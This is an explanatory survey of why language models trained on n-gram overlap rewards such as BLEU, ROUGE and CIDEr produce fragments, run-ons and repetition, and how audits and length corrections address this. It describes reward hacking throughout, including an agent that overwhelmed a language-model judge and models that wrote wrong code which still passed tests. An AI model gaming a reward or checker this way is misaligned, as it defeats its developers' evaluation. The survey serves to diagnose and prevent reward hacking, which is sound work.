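# Remedies for degenerate text when training language models on n-gram overlap rewards

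## Overlap rewards and how training on them goes wrong

An overlap reward scores a language model's output by the word sequences it shares with one or more reference texts (example answers). The overlap scores BLEU for machine translation (2002), ROUGE for summaries (2004) and CIDEr for image captions (2014) were originally ways to compare finished systems. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also used these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

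The score can go up while the text gets worse. For example, sentences may stop halfway, or outputs may run on until the length limit cuts them off. Output is degenerate when it scores well but a reader would judge it broken or poor. There are about half a dozen standard remedies. Some correct the reward so that a different output scores highest. Others leave the reward unchanged and restrain the policy, which is the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over outputs. A few only filter the output by blocking certain strings.

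People accept the risk because overlap scores are fast to compute and save human work. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), estimated that even a simple manual evaluation of summaries, on the scale of one annual research competition, would take more than 3,000 hours of human work. A counting program needs no human work or trained judge, and it always gives the same output the same score. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found BLEU up to 48 times faster to compute than an 8-billion-parameter reward model (a network trained on human preferences to grade text). Some hosted training services now offer ready-made overlap scores. Training on these scores doesn't always cause degeneration, and the results can be good. When Chang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on BLEU, its average over four instruction-following benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for training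 on the reward model.

### What the scores count

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. "Police killed the gunman" has four 1-grams, three 2-grams, two 3-grams and one 4-gram. All the scores below start from the n-grams that an output $y$ has in common with a reference text $s$, and they need a rule for n-grams that occur more than once. The usual rule is the clipped count: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference text. If $C_y(g)$ is the number of times n-gram $g$ occurs in $y$, the number of clipped matches of length n is

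$$m_n=\sum_{g}\min\big(C_y(g),\,C_s(g)\big).$$

With several reference texts, BLEU caps each $n$-gram's count at its highest count in any one of them. The total number of $n$-grams in $y$ is $T_n(y)$.

BLEU is built on precision, the share of the output's n-grams that match, $p_n=m_n/T_n(y)$. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), took the geometric mean of the precisions for n = 1 to 4 and multiplied it by a brevity penalty, BP:

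$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference text closest to it in length. Without the penalty, very short outputs would score highest. Their example is the two-word output "of the". Both words and the single 2-gram occur in the reference texts, so both precisions are perfect. The reference text closest in length has 16 words, which makes the penalty $e^{-7}$, or about 0.0009. Outputs that are too long get no separate penalty, because every extra word already lowers precision.

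Papineni and colleagues designed all this for a whole test set. They pooled counts and lengths over hundreds of sentences, and they warned that scores on single sentences often depart from human judgment. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each single output, which is where BLEU is at its worst: one sentence without a matching 4-gram has $p_4=0$, and the geometric mean drops to zero with it. Chang and colleagues got round this with smoothing, which replaces such zeros with small positive values. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, switched to a different score, GLEU. It pools the n-grams of all four lengths and takes the smaller of precision and recall, recall being the share of the *reference text's* n-grams that the output reproduces:

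$$\text{GLEU}=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{4} m_n}{\sum_{n=1}^{4} T_n(y)},\ \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{4} m_n}{\sum_{n=1}^{4} T_n(s)}\right)$$

ROUGE-N is plain recall at one n-gram length, $\text{ROUGE-N}=m_n/T_n(s)$. ROUGE-L drops fixed-length n-grams and uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed:

$$R=\frac{\text{LCS}(y,s)}{\text{length}(s)},\qquad P=\frac{\text{LCS}(y,s)}{\text{length}(y)},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

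Lin gave a general version with an adjustable weight between $P$ and $R$, and the summarisation competitions set that weight so high that only recall counted. Anyone who trains on "ROUGE" needs to know which version the code computes, because making an output longer can lower $F_1$ but not recall.

One of Lin's examples shows how coarse these counts are. The reference text is "police killed the gunman", and the two candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares three words and one 2-gram ("the gunman") with the reference, so ROUGE-2 gives both 1/3. GLEU also scores them equally, with 4 matches out of 10, and unsmoothed BLEU gives both zero. Only ROUGE-L scores them differently, giving the first 0.75 and the second 0.5.

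Image captioning has its own score, because a caption dataset usually holds several captions per image and because stock phrases such as "a picture of" fit almost any of them. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, gave each n-gram a tf-idf weight: its frequency in the caption, times the logarithm of the number of images in the dataset divided by the number of images whose captions contain it. An n-gram that turns up everywhere therefore counts for little. The weights for all n-grams of length n form a vector $\mathbf g^n$, and the score is a cosine similarity between vectors, averaged over the set $S$ of reference captions. The version people train on, CIDEr-D, adds clipping and a length penalty:

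$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n=\frac{10}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} e^{-\frac{(l(y)-l(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}}\cdot\frac{\min(\mathbf g^n(y),\mathbf g^n(s))\cdot \mathbf g^n(s)}{\|\mathbf g^n(y)\|\,\|\mathbf g^n(s)\|}$$

Here $l$ is length in words and $\sigma=6$, and the final score is the average over n = 1 to 4.

### From a score to a training signal

Training on an overlap reward normally starts from a model that has already had ordinary supervised training. That training minimises the maximum-likelihood loss, which raises the probability of each next token $w^*_t$ of the reference text, given the input $x$ and the reference tokens before it:

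$$L_{\text{ML}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(w^*_t\mid x,\,w^*_1,\dots,w^*_{t-1})$$

This loss has two known weaknesses. During training the model continues from the reference text, but in use it continues from its own output, so early mistakes lead to contexts it was never trained on. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the loss also does not rank wrong outputs against each other, because they never appear in training.

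Policy-gradient training addresses both. The model samples an output $y$, the scoring rule computes its reward $r(y)$, and the update raises the probability of $y$ if the reward beats a baseline $b$ and lowers it otherwise. The direction of the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

Nothing here requires a derivative of $r$, which is why a counting rule will do as a reward. The baseline does not change the update on average, provided that it does not depend on the sampled output, but a good one makes training much less noisy. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016), Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues used the score of the model's own greedy output $\hat y$, the one it produces by taking the likeliest word at every step:

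$$A(y)=r(y)-r(\hat y)$$

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common choice for large language models, samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the group's average:

$$A(y_i)=\frac{r(y_i)-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. (The full GRPO objective also has a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen copy of the starting model.)

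The advantage $A$ applies to the whole output, so training reinforces every token in an above-average output equally, including a dangling "a" at the end. GRPO also rescales scores within each group, so small differences can have as much effect as large ones. Four outputs with ROUGE-L scores of 0.20, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.22 produce the same advantages, about −1.4 for the worst and +1.4 for the best, as four outputs with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. If the outputs are equally good and differ only in incidental wording, the policy still learns to favor the wording that scored higher.

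### The forms that degeneration takes

Captioning researchers call the general problem gaming. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, used the word for sentences that people judge poor and an automated metric scores highly. The main forms, with invented captions for the first two, are these:

- The output ends in a fragment: "a man riding a horse on a beach with a".
- The output fails to end and runs to the length limit: "a man riding a horse on a beach on a horse on a beach on a horse…"
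- The wording stays literally close to the reference text and the meaning goes: "A young dog is preparing to blow out her candle", for a picture of a girl.
- The output repeats itself: "foto aérea aérea aérea da cidade" ("aerial aerial aerial photo of the city").

When Rennie and colleagues trained on CIDEr-D, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gain in score, despite the metric's clipping and length penalty. Their scoring did not yet count the end-of-sequence token as a word, so a caption was not penalized for ending before its noun.

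They also met the opposite failure, in which outputs run too long. If the reward does not cover the first end marker in an output, training does not teach the policy to produce one, so it keeps generating. Rewarding recall also encourages length, and Vedantam and colleagues noted early that ROUGE tends to favour long sentences for this reason. Other kinds of reward can cause the same failure. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on several rewards. Only a learned reward model drove outputs to the 1,024-token limit, which they reached by step 60. The model trained on ROUGE-L averaged 182 words, slightly fewer than the untrained model's 194.

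Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021) wrote the sentence about the dog with the candle by hand to test the metrics in *CIDEr-R*, so it isn't the output of a trained model. But it shows that an overlap reward can favor a wrong sentence over a correct one. The test sentence has "dog" where the reference has "girl", and the other nine words are identical. It gets a BLEU of 70.7 out of 100. The correct paraphrase "A young girl is getting ready to blow out her candle" gets 58.8, because changing a phrase breaks more n-grams than changing a noun. CIDEr-D also scores the dog sentence higher.

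In trained systems the damage is harder to see, because the text still looks fluent. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the BLEU score of Google's translation system, but human evaluation did not reflect the gain. A summarisation experiment produced higher ROUGE scores but less readable summaries. One warning sign that doesn't require human evaluation is a rise in one overlap score while similar scores fall. When Rennie and colleagues trained a captioning model on METEOR, an overlap score that also matches stems and synonyms, METEOR rose from 24.1 to 25.9, but CIDEr fell from 90.9 to 80.5 and BLEU from 28.6 to 25.3. Training on CIDEr raised all four scores they measured. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern in spoken question answering, where each metric was best when it was the reward, usually at the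 expense of the others.

### Why repetition pays less than it seems to, and when it still pays

Clipping makes repeating "the" a poor way to earn an overlap reward. Papineni and colleagues scored seven copies of "the" against "The cat is on the mat". Unclipped precision would be 7/7, but clipped precision is 2/7 because the reference contains the word only twice. The reference never contains "the the", so 2-gram precision is zero, and so is unsmoothed BLEU. GLEU is 2 matches out of 22 n-grams, or 0.09. ROUGE-1 recall is 2/6, the same as for two copies of "the".

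But clipping only removes credit for the repeated word itself. The repeat still lengthens the output, which reduces the brevity penalty when the output is too short. Suppose a policy has produced the first five words of a ten-word reference text and cannot predict the sixth well. If it stops, all its precisions are 1, the brevity penalty is $e^{-1}$, and BLEU is 0.37. If it adds three repeats that match nothing, precision falls, but the brevity penalty is milder and BLEU rises to 0.40. The correct continuation would score much higher, so padding helps only when the policy has no better words to produce, as often happens.

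CIDEr-D's length penalty gives models a much stronger incentive to repeat words when reference texts are long. Vedantam and colleagues anticipated that models might repeat confident words to reach the right length, and they added clipping to prevent it. Clipping mostly works on the usual English caption data, where reference captions average 10.5 words and vary little in length. Dos Santos and colleagues trained on Portuguese captions from Instagram, with a single reference text per image and an average length of 37.8 words. At that length, a ten-word caption is 28 words short and keeps about 0.002% of its similarity score. Almost any padding raises the score, and the trained models wrote "aérea aérea aérea" and "casas casas" ("houses houses"). Milder repetition appeared in English when dos Santos and colleagues kept only one reference caption per image, as in "a black and white cat sitting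 in a mirror looking in a mirror".

The effect looks smaller with current language models, and the evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 8.59% of the 2-grams in the ROUGE-L-trained model's answers were repeats, against 4.69% for the untrained model, and the answers tended to be generic. GPT-4 rated them 3.37 out of 5 on average, below the untrained model's 3.59, but human annotators rated them slightly higher than the untrained model's, 3.31 against 3.21. Supervised training on the same reference texts also gave a high repetition rate, 8.29%, so some of the repetition may come from the texts rather than the reward. With ROUGE-L training, the GPT-4 rating fell further for the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 3.21 to 2.62.

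## Checking what the reward pays for before training

Scoring a few handwritten outputs with an overlap reward can show whether it will produce broken text, without a model or a training run. The test uses a prompt from the training data, its reference text, and a mix of good and degenerate outputs. If a degenerate output scores higher than a good one, training will favor it whenever the policy samples both.

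Reward designers in other fields also check what their rewards favor. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used nine published reward functions for self-driving cars to compare a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) calls a reward "order-preserving" if successful attempts outscore failed ones, which a designer can also check before training.

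### A worked example

Suppose the reward is ROUGE-2 F1 and the reference text is "a man is riding a horse on a beach", which has eight 2-grams. With $m$ matches, and $T$ again counting the 2-grams in the output $y$ and the reference text $s$, the score simplifies to

$$F_1=\frac{2m}{T(y)+T(s)}.$$

| Output | 2-grams | Matches | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man riding a horse on a beach | 7 | 6 | 0.80 |
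| a man riding a horse on a | 6 | 5 | 0.71 |
| a man riding a horse on a street | 7 | 5 | 0.67 |
| a man riding a horse | 4 | 3 | 0.50 |
| someone rides a horse along the shore | 6 | 1 | 0.14 |

The fragment has the second-highest score. It scores higher than "a man riding a horse", which is complete and true, and five times as high as the paraphrase. The false caption about a street also scores higher than "a man riding a horse" and the paraphrase.

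The most informative comparison is between the fragment and "a man riding a horse", because they differ only in the dangling "on a". Knox and colleagues recommend making such pairs by changing a bad output just enough to remove the fault, then scoring both versions. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) in effect did this for a whole model in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*. They trained a captioning model on CIDEr, and 46.44% of its captions ended in phrases like "with a" or "on a". "A man doing a trick on a skateboard on a" scored 146.5, well above the model's average of 101.8. When they removed the bad endings, the average fell to 96.1.

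The audit should use the same scoring code as training, since even minor options change the scores. For example, ROUGE has an option to reduce words to their stems, so that "rides" matches "riding". Turning it on doubles the paraphrase's score to 0.29, but the paraphrase still ranks last.

### Why stopping before the noun pays

The same formula gives the point at which the policy does better to stop. Write $N=T(y)+T(s)$ and suppose the policy adds one more word, which completes a matching 2-gram with probability $q$. The expected score becomes $2(m+q)/(N+1)$. This is higher than the current $2m/N$ exactly when

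$$q>\frac{m}{N}=\frac{F_1}{2}.$$

So another word pays only if its chance of matching is more than half the current score. At "a man riding a horse on a" the score is 0.71, and the policy should guess the last word only if it is at least 36% sure of it. The table gives the same answer: $0.80q+0.67(1-q)$ reaches 0.71 at about $q=0.36$. (Counting the end marker as a word lowers this to about 16%.)

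The thresholds for the two words before "beach" are lower, 25% for "on" and 31% for "a", and those words are much easier to guess. A beach could also be called a shore, a coast or just sand, but "on" is nearly always followed by "a" or "the". The policy therefore learns to produce the easy function words and stop before the noun. This happens because training averages over samples, and if the noun is right less than 36% of the time, captions that stop at "on a" score higher on average than captions with one more word.

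A threshold like this is useful because a person can disagree with it. Few readers would accept a caption ending in "a" just because the writer was only 30% sure of the noun. Knox and colleagues similarly calculated, for the self-driving rewards, how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would score higher. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would still beat staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

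Captions that run on too long should have their own test strings. "A man is riding a horse on a beach on a beach on a beach" has 14 2-grams, of which 8 match the reference, so its F1 is 0.73, against 1.0 for the same caption without the repeats. F1 penalizes the repeats, but the run-on still scores higher than "a man riding a horse". Under plain recall, the caption scores 1.0 with or without the repeats.

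### From a few strings to a dataset

A handful of captions can prove that a flaw exists, but can't show how common it is. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested metrics on a larger scale by automatically damaging human-written texts, for which it cut off the ends, repeated words or swapped sentences. A metric failed if its average score did not drop as the damage increased. On news summaries, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L failed the truncation test.

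In BERTScore, a metric that compares words by their neural representations, the cause was that precision rose as the text got shorter and cancelled the loss of recall. This probably happened because summaries of the same article overlap more at the beginning than at the end. On single-sentence translations, where the two human versions differed by only a few words, every metric tested passed the truncation test. A reward that is safe on one dataset can fail on another, so the test strings should come from the training data.

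Whether an audit predicts what training will do is a separate question, and the best evidence comes from outside text overlap. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control rules by citing the features that mattered. A program can compute exactly which features those are, so the true quality of every explanation was known. Before training, they measured each flawed reward's selection error: the share of pairs in which it prefers the worse text, with ties counting half. (In the horse table, ROUGE-2 gets four of the six pairs of a good and a bad caption wrong, but a hand-picked set says nothing about frequency.)

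One of their rewards measured recall with no precision term, like ROUGE recall, and had a selection error of 0.132 in the audit. During training, the model learned to pad its answers with extra features, and the reward reached 0.974 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.692. Training on the exact reward raised true quality to 0.871. A reward that checked only the decision had a much higher selection error, 0.504, but the model didn't exploit it. Nearly every output received the maximum reward within a few steps, and learning stopped.

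The error rate alone isn't enough to predict how training will fail. It also matters whether the reward overrates bad outputs and whether the policy can reach those outputs. With that information and a short pilot run, the audit predicted which kind of failure each reward would cause. It did not reliably predict how severe the failure would be, which varied between training setups.

### What an inverted pair proves

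There are two main formal definitions of reward hacking, and the audit bears on them differently. Both compare the true reward $R$, meaning what the designer actually wants, with a proxy $\tilde R$ that training uses instead. Write $J(\pi,R)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that it ranks the wrong way round:

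$$J(\pi,\tilde R)<J(\pi',\tilde R)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R)>J(\pi',R).$$

One bad pair in an audit is enough to show that a proxy reward is hackable. Let $\pi$ always write "a man riding a horse" for that picture and $\pi'$ always write the fragment. But unhackability is too strict to use as a pass mark. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all possible policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. No overlap score will meet that condition, with or without remedies, so a remedy can only be judged against particular failures.

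*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a weaker requirement, under which a proxy only has to correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, which here would be the starting model. Hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the policy with a lower expected true reward than the base policy, $J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a summarization model on ROUGE-L in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. Its ROUGE scores rose, but human raters gave its summaries 4.18 out of 10 for readability, compared with 6.76 for the supervised model. One summary trailed off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while a more readable summary of the same article scored 44.00.

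This definition also explains why a good correlation with human ratings is weak evidence that a reward is safe to train on. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the captioning models had a bad-ending rate of 0.0% before reinforcement learning, so a correlation measured on those captions would not show how the reward scores fragments. The models must still have sampled a few fragments during training, or reinforcement learning would have had none to reinforce.

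### Searching for exploits nobody thought of

Hand-written strings only test for failures that somebody has imagined. He et al. warn that a metric can pass all their tests and still have blind spots. Their automatic search against BERTScore found damaging substitutions that their list had missed, such as "eight" for "seven" and "they" for "he".

Some exploits are probably too strange for anyone to think of when writing test strings by hand. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an English-to-German translation model on BLEURT, a learned metric. The model produced the same garbled German hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. BLEURT gives that review a score of 0.83 when the reference text is "May the sunshine always be with you."

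The simplest search is to sample many outputs per prompt from the starting model, score them all and read the top scorers. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, did something close to this with COMET, another learned metric. They sampled candidate translations, used the metric to choose among them, and found that it penalized wrong numbers and names too little. Sampling from the starting model also shows which high-scoring outputs reinforcement learning is likely to find first.

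A second step is to alter the highest-scoring outputs and score them again. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tried this kind of search on deliberately faulty answer checkers. The search drew from a fixed pool of answer templates and found an exploit in the math checker within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all 100. Exploits in real rewards should take longer to find, because these bugs were planted.

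If a search finds no exploits, the reward may be sound or the search may be too weak. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write wrong code that would still pass a task's tests. One model succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and a stronger one on 57.8%. Someone also has to read the results, because when the stronger model hadn't seen the correct solution, 31% of its supposed exploits turned out to be that solution. Many of the top-scoring outputs under overlap rewards will likewise be good ones.

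A short training run is the most thorough way to search for flaws in a reward. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tested its answer checker on altered versions of correct solutions. It also trained an agent with the checker as the reward, and the agent learned to overwhelm the checker's language-model judge with its outputs. Adding a style check to the checker stopped this.

### Three kinds of remedy and two tests

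After an audit reveals a failure, a remedy can correct the reward, restrain the policy or filter the output. The style check in *Gaia2* corrected the reward by changing which outputs score highest. A KL penalty restrains the policy without changing the reward, and a ban on certain word sequences filters the output.

This division is not standard. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts remedies by whether they make the reward less crude, limit how strongly training optimizes it, or let the policy and its evaluator develop together. The first two correspond roughly to correcting and restraining. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists regularization, better reward models and the removal of known biases such as length; the last two would count as corrections here. Neither paper has a separate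 group for filters, which are common in text generation and easy to mistake for a solution.

Two tests help to tell the kinds of remedy apart. The scoring test repeats the audit with the remedy in place and checks whether the degenerate string still outscores the good one. It should use the reward alone, without any penalty that depends on the policy. With a KL penalty, the fragment still scores 0.71 and the complete caption 0.50, so the penalty has not corrected the reward, even if the trained model's captions look good. A filter that forbids captions ending in "a" doesn't correct it either, because the next fragment down, "a man riding a horse on", scores 0.62, still more than the complete caption.

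The removal test consists of switching the remedy off or training for longer to see whether the failure returns. Removing a filter from a finished model should bring the fragments back at once if the policy still gives them high probability, while removing a restraint should bring them back only after more training. Laidlaw and colleagues made a similar comparison with a chatbot, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37 on the true reward. Training with a KL penalty raised the score to 16.81, and training without any penalty lowered it to 9.16.

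When the remedy is a corrected reward, switching it off is uninformative because that just restores the old reward. The longer run is the useful test, since a clean result early in training proves little. In a small simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the reward and the share of hacked answers rose together, and correctness eventually fell. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which true performance improved for a while, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising.

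A correction can also cause good outputs to be scored wrongly, so the scoring test needs to include several kinds of them. Ray found that a stricter math checker rejected partial answers that another checker accepted, but it could read the answer format in only 76% of the test cases, compared with 90% for the other. With an overlap reward, the outputs most at risk are paraphrases like "someone rides a horse along the shore", which have the lowest scores in the table and can easily stay lowest after a correction eliminates the fragment.

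## Correcting length and sentence endings in the metric

When an audit finds that fragments or run-ons outscore complete sentences, small changes to the scoring code are the first remedy to try, because they take almost no work and can change which output scores highest. The term "length normalization" is confusing here because people use it for three separate operations. A metric can adjust its score for the length of the output. A training loss can divide each output's contribution by its number of tokens. A decoder, the procedure that picks the final text from the model's probabilities, can adjust for length when it compares candidates. Only the first of these corrects the reward, so a length problem that starts in the loss or the decoder can persist even with a good metric.

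### Length in the metric

BLEU's brevity penalty was designed to stop very short outputs from scoring well on precision alone, and it also discourages fragments. For the earlier reference text "a man is riding a horse on a beach", a policy might have written "a man riding a horse on a" and be unsure of the noun. Without the penalty, BLEU's four precisions give the fragment 0.71, the caption ending in "beach" 0.77 and the one ending in "street" 0.59. Finishing then raises the expected score only if the policy is at least 66% sure of "beach". The penalty multiplies the fragment's score by 0.75 and the two longer captions' scores by 0.88, which changes the scores to 0.53, 0.68 and 0.52. Finishing now raises the expected score if the policy is at least about 4% sure of "beach".

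That is arguably too low, since the policy now scores better on average by writing "beach" even when it is 95% sure the word is wrong. The penalty therefore leads the policy to guess instead of leaving a fragment. It also depends only on length, so the complete caption "a man riding a horse" loses more than half its score for being four words short.

GLEU, the smaller of precision and recall, goes further in the same direction. When the output is shorter than the reference text, recall is smaller. Its denominator is fixed, so an extra word can never lower the score. The fragment and the "street" caption both get 0.57, and the "beach" caption gets 0.70. When the output is longer than the reference text, precision is smaller, and every unmatched word lowers the score.

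For outputs that run on, the usual correction is to replace recall with F1, which penalizes unmatched words, but often only slightly. By the rule from the audit, adding a word raises the expected score if its chance of matching is more than half the current score, so when the score is low, even a word that is unlikely to match can raise it. This may explain why, when Paulus and colleagues first used ROUGE-2 as the reward for summarization, the summaries almost always reached the maximum length, often ending abruptly. They then switched to ROUGE-L. Their supervised model, from which reinforcement learning started, had an F1 of 14.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-2 and 35.5 on ROUGE-L. At those scores, an extra word would need a chance of matching above about 7% to raise the expected ROUGE-2 score, but above about 18% to raise the expected ROUGE-L score. The comparison isn't decisive, because a single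 word in the right order is also easier to match than two words in a row. Even with ROUGE-L, the most common readability problem was short, truncated sentences near the end of the summaries.

A reward can also charge for length directly. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained models on math and science questions with a reward that included such a charge:

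$$R_{\text{overlong}}(y)=\min\left\{0,\ 0.3\cdot\frac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{buffer}})-|y|}{L_{\text{buffer}}}\right\}$$

With a limit of 4,096 tokens and a buffer of 512, outputs of up to 3,584 tokens receive no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily to 0.3 at the limit. This was moderate when a correct answer earned 1 point, but it would be twice a ROUGE-2 reward of 0.15, so anyone using the formula with an overlap reward should rescale it. The penalty also doesn't discourage repetition in outputs well below the limit.

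### Smoothing and short translations

A brevity penalty can become too weak when other parts of the score change. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, found this in the translation systems of the time, which combined a set of hand-built scores with tunable weights. One popular tuning method, pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), sampled pairs of candidate translations for the same sentence and trained a ranker to prefer the one with the higher BLEU. Like GRPO, it learned from differences between outputs for one input, so it needed a score for single sentences. It used BLEU+1, which avoids zeros by adding one to every count:

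$$p_n=\frac{m_n+1}{T_n(y)+1}$$

Systems tuned this way produced translations that were too short. Nakov and colleagues traced part of the problem to the smoothing in BLEU+1. The smoothing adds an extra match, which implies an extra word in the reference text, but the brevity penalty still uses the original reference length $r$, so it is too weak for the smoothed precision. Their simplest fix is to use $r+1$ in the penalty. For an eight-word output and a ten-word reference text, this lowers the factor that multiplies the score from 0.78 to 0.69.

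Scoring each sentence alone also contributed to the problem. Corpus-level BLEU adds up lengths over the whole test set, so one long translation can make up for a short one. At the sentence level, a translation that is slightly too long loses precision without any compensating gain, even if the corpus as a whole is too short. Nakov and colleagues got translations of the right length when they had PRO optimize a corpus-level BLEU, scoring each candidate together with running totals from earlier translations. The combination of PRO with BLEU+1 also caused some of the bias, since MIRA, another tuning algorithm, did not produce short translations with the same sentence-level score.

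The paper's fixes raised test BLEU by up to 0.65 points on one Arabic-English dataset and 0.37 on another. Overcorrecting is also easy. The paper tested a combination of three changes from earlier work: a bonus for longer outputs, a rescaled reference length and different smoothing of the precisions. This combination produced extremely long translations and lowered BLEU by seven points.

None of this work used reinforcement learning on a neural network, so the size of the effect may differ in that setting. But the mismatch is in the formula for smoothed sentence-level BLEU, so it affects anyone who trains on that metric, and using $r+1$ takes one line of code. A simple check is to compare the total length of the outputs with that of the reference texts during training.

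### Length in the training loss

Some length drift has nothing to do with the score. In its original form, GRPO averages over the tokens of each output before it averages over the group. Leaving out the clipping that limits the size of updates, the direction of the update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A(y_i)}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in output $i$. Since $\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, each token gets a push of $A(y_i)/|y_i|$. Suppose two outputs have an advantage of +1, and one has 50 tokens and the other 500. Training reinforces each token of the short one ten times as strongly. If both have an advantage of −1, training suppresses each token of the long one only a tenth as strongly. The division thus favors short outputs among the good ones and long outputs among the bad ones.

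Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, described this bias and proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops the division by $|y_i|$ or replaces it with a constant such as the maximum length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under ordinary GRPO, outputs kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth, and wrong answers in particular became much shorter. They also found the bias in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO descends. These implementations divide by output length, although the published PPO formula does not. They suspect that programmers kept the division from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

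Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which matters particularly for overlap rewards. Without that division, a group of outputs with nearly equal scores has little effect on training, and incidental differences in wording count for less.

Whether outputs grow longer or shorter depends on the balance between above-average and below-average outputs. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on correct and incorrect answers together produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated a similar comparison without the length division and found the same performance trends, so the bias probably affects length more than accuracy.

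With the same model and settings, GRPO made outputs longer, while GSPO, a variant that weights and clips whole outputs instead of single tokens, made them shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues found that GSPO's clipping discards more below-average outputs than above-average ones, and that the remaining outputs mostly push the model toward short outputs. Multiplying each output's loss by its length cancels the division by length. With this change, the average output of their two text-only models rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens and from 6,757 to 11,014.

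They counted the extra length as a gain because it came with more correct answers on reasoning problems. In a caption or a translation, it would more likely be a fault. Their experiments also show that the task can affect output length more than the loss does. When they added harder math questions to the training data, outputs grew longer even under unmodified GSPO, presumably because correct answers to those questions needed more steps.

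For short captions, the loss-level bias is small. Counting the end marker, the horse fragment has 8 tokens and the finished caption has 9, so with equal advantages each token in the fragment gets only 12.5% more weight. The bias can be large for summaries and open-ended answers, whose lengths can differ by a factor of ten. Changing the loss does not change any score, so by the scoring test it does not correct the reward. If the audit shows no advantage for long or short outputs but the length still drifts, the loss is the next place to look.

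### Length in the decoder

Beam search keeps several partial outputs at each step, extends them and finally picks the most probable complete one. An output's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, all of them negative, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a five-token output has a log-probability of −3.5 and an eight-token output −5.5. Beam search therefore prefers short outputs, and the usual remedy is to divide by some function of length before comparing. Google's 2016 translation system used

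$$\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\left(\frac{5+|y|}{6}\right)^{\alpha}},$$

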